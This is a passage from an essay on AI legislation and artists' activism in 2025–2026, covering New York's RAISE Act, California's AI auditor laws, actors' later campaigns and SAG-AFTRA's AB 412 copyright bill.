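New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was the second state law on frontier models, after SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

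Technology companies lobbied against the bill for the rest of the year, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of it with the text of California's SB 53. She signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with the 15 days SB 53 generally allows. It also created a state office to oversee developers.

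Eight days earlier, Hochul had signed two bills for performers, both with SAG-AFTRA's support. One requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of people who have died. As in California in 2024, the performers' bills came before the frontier AI bill. Artists do not seem to have followed with a letter like the one they wrote for SB 1047, and it is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA took any position on the RAISE Act.

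Unlike Newsom with SB 53, Hochul looked hard to persuade. She took almost all the time she had, and the bill lost some of its strongest provisions in the negotiations. If performers had formed a lasting movement on catastrophic risk in 2024, this was a good opportunity for it to act. The organisers of the 2024 letter were working in California, and most of its signatories lived there, which partly excuses their inaction.

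### California's auditing laws

SB 1047 would have required independent audits of frontier developers, but SB 53 did not. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 requires a state register of these auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from performing the audits the law covers. SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. Both laws are meant to ensure that auditors are competent and independent, but neither requires a particular developer to undergo an audit.

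SB 813 had few supporters at first. An earlier version would have given companies some protection in court if a private body had certified their AI models as safe. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed only the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, and 21 individuals in support. EFF opposed the bill, as did TechEquity Action, which works with labor on technology and had signed the letter for SB 7, but no union was listed on either side.

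By July the bill had changed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted the support of "a variety of AI safety advocacy organizations". The Alliance for Secure AI argued that there were no consistent requirements for testing advanced AI and no reliable standards for who was qualified to test it. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, would support the bill if McNerney amended it. The list of supporters still included no union or artists' group.

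The draft did include something for labor, a seat on a new seven-member commission for a person who represented workers' interests. Encode objected that the governor would appoint too many of the members, and the author agreed to let the Senate Rules Committee fill the workers' seat and the Speaker of the Assembly fill another. Encode's concern was the balance of power between the governor and the legislature, not labor. The seat seems to have been dropped later, since in a subsequent CalMatters summary the commission's work goes to a state agency advised by working groups.

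McNerney wrote both SB 813, which AI safety groups wanted, and SB 947, which unions wanted, and he was carrying both bills in the summer of 2026. Oakland Privacy is the only organisation on both lists of supporters. The opponents overlapped more, with CalChamber, the technology group TechNet and a business association from the San Fernando Valley area objecting to both bills, although some of them said amendments could change their position.

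Unions could have found a reason to care about auditing, since the laws cover audits of many kinds of AI, not only frontier models. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, TechEquity Action argued for the bill by citing automated systems with error rates above 90% that had affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance. But in July 2025 the bill had only three registered supporters: TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition. No union or AI safety group was among them, so the unions' absence may show only that few people are interested in a register of auditors.

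OpenAI supported both auditing laws, as Xinhua reported, after fighting SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic had moved further by June 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and said the government should be able to block the release of dangerous ones. These positions made AI safety law even harder to present as a fight against Silicon Valley than it had been with SB 53.

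### What the 2024 signatories did next

Joseph Gordon-Levitt came closest to continuing the 2024 campaign. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. This demand was much more radical than anything in SB 1047.

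His own comment on the statement raised more familiar harms, saying that people wanted AI tools that could cure diseases, but not AI that imitated humans, groomed children and made money from advertising. Even the actor with the closest ties to AI safety mixed catastrophic risk with his other complaints about the industry. His signature is therefore good evidence that he still opposed the AI companies, but weaker evidence that he was thinking mainly about disasters.

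In December 2025 Gordon-Levitt also helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, an organisation for people across the entertainment industry. Its founders named four concerns: consent and payment for the use of artists' work, jobs, deepfakes, and the place of humans in creative work. These are close to SAG-AFTRA's traditional concerns and do not include catastrophic risk. The coalition did give artists the kind of permanent organisation they had lacked in 2024, when the campaign for SB 1047 relied on the bill's sponsors.

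Sean Astin and Fran Drescher signed another letter in early 2026, this one about copyright. About 700 people signed it, more than five times as many as had signed the first version of the 2024 letter, according to The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan, R.E.M, 700 other artists sign open letter condemning AI "theft"*. The signatories, who also included Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, accused technology companies of stealing artists' work and asked them to pay for licenses instead.

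The two letters are compatible, but the copyright letter called for companies to share the benefits of AI more fairly, while the superintelligence statement called for them to stop building one kind of AI. The copyright letter's signatories wrote that the country could have "advanced, rapidly developing AI" and still respect creators' rights. A person worried about catastrophic risk might object to the rapid development even if every artist had been paid. Astin could reasonably hold both views, since SB 1047 did not ban advanced AI either.

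### SAG-AFTRA's own bill

SAG-AFTRA sponsored AB 412, a copyright bill, with the Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design the look of films and games. NAVA was also a cosponsor when the bill launched in March 2025. California already required AI developers to publish a general summary of their training data. AB 412 would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their specific works for training.

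The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the bill's June 2026 version. A developer would have to keep a record of the copyrighted works it knew it had used to train a model, and make reasonable efforts to identify others. An illustrator who had registered her drawings with the US Copyright Office could send the developer a digital "fingerprint" of them, a compact code that captures an image's distinctive features. The developer would have 30 days to compare the fingerprint with its training data and tell her which of her drawings it had used or probably used.

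If the developer failed to answer, the artist could sue for $1,000 or her actual losses, whichever was greater. Each late day would count as a separate violation, so a ten-day delay could cost the developer at least $10,000. Unlike SB 1047, AB 412 would let artists enforce the law themselves.

Joely Fisher, then SAG-AFTRA's secretary-treasurer, testified for the bill in 2025. She argued that everything AI generates "originates from a human creative source", so the owners of that work needed to know when companies used it. She did not want AI companies to "harvest others' intellectual property in the dark" (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Many actors would benefit only indirectly, because studios usually own the copyright in films. The bill would be more useful to illustrators and writers who own their work.

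EFF had sided with the Labor Federation on SB 7 and SB 947, but it opposed AB 412. It celebrated when the bill stalled in July 2025, and Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, described the bill as a threat to small developers. When legislators took it up again the next year, EFF argued that compliance was practically impossible because much of the required information did not exist (Techdirt, *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, 2026). The bill's sponsors partly addressed this objection in the June version, which required only "reasonable efforts" to identify works the developer did not already know about. AB 412 was still before a Senate committee that month, 15 months after its launch.

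SAG-AFTRA was therefore still willing to fight AI developers, but over the use of its members' work. Its other priorities in 2026 were similar. In SAG-AFTRA's *A Letter From the Secretary-Treasurer* (2026), Michelle Hurd, Fisher's successor, told members about her recent lobbying trips to Washington and Sacramento. She had spoken for SB 1050, a California bill that would make advertisers disclose their use of synthetic performers. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a law that September requiring companies to label AI-generated performers.

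Hurd's letter also covered the safety of broadcast journalists and tax credits for local news, but not frontier models or catastrophic risk. She and Astin had gone to an AFL-CIO summit on AI and workers, where SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who had signed the 2024 artists' letter, gave a presentation on deepfakes.
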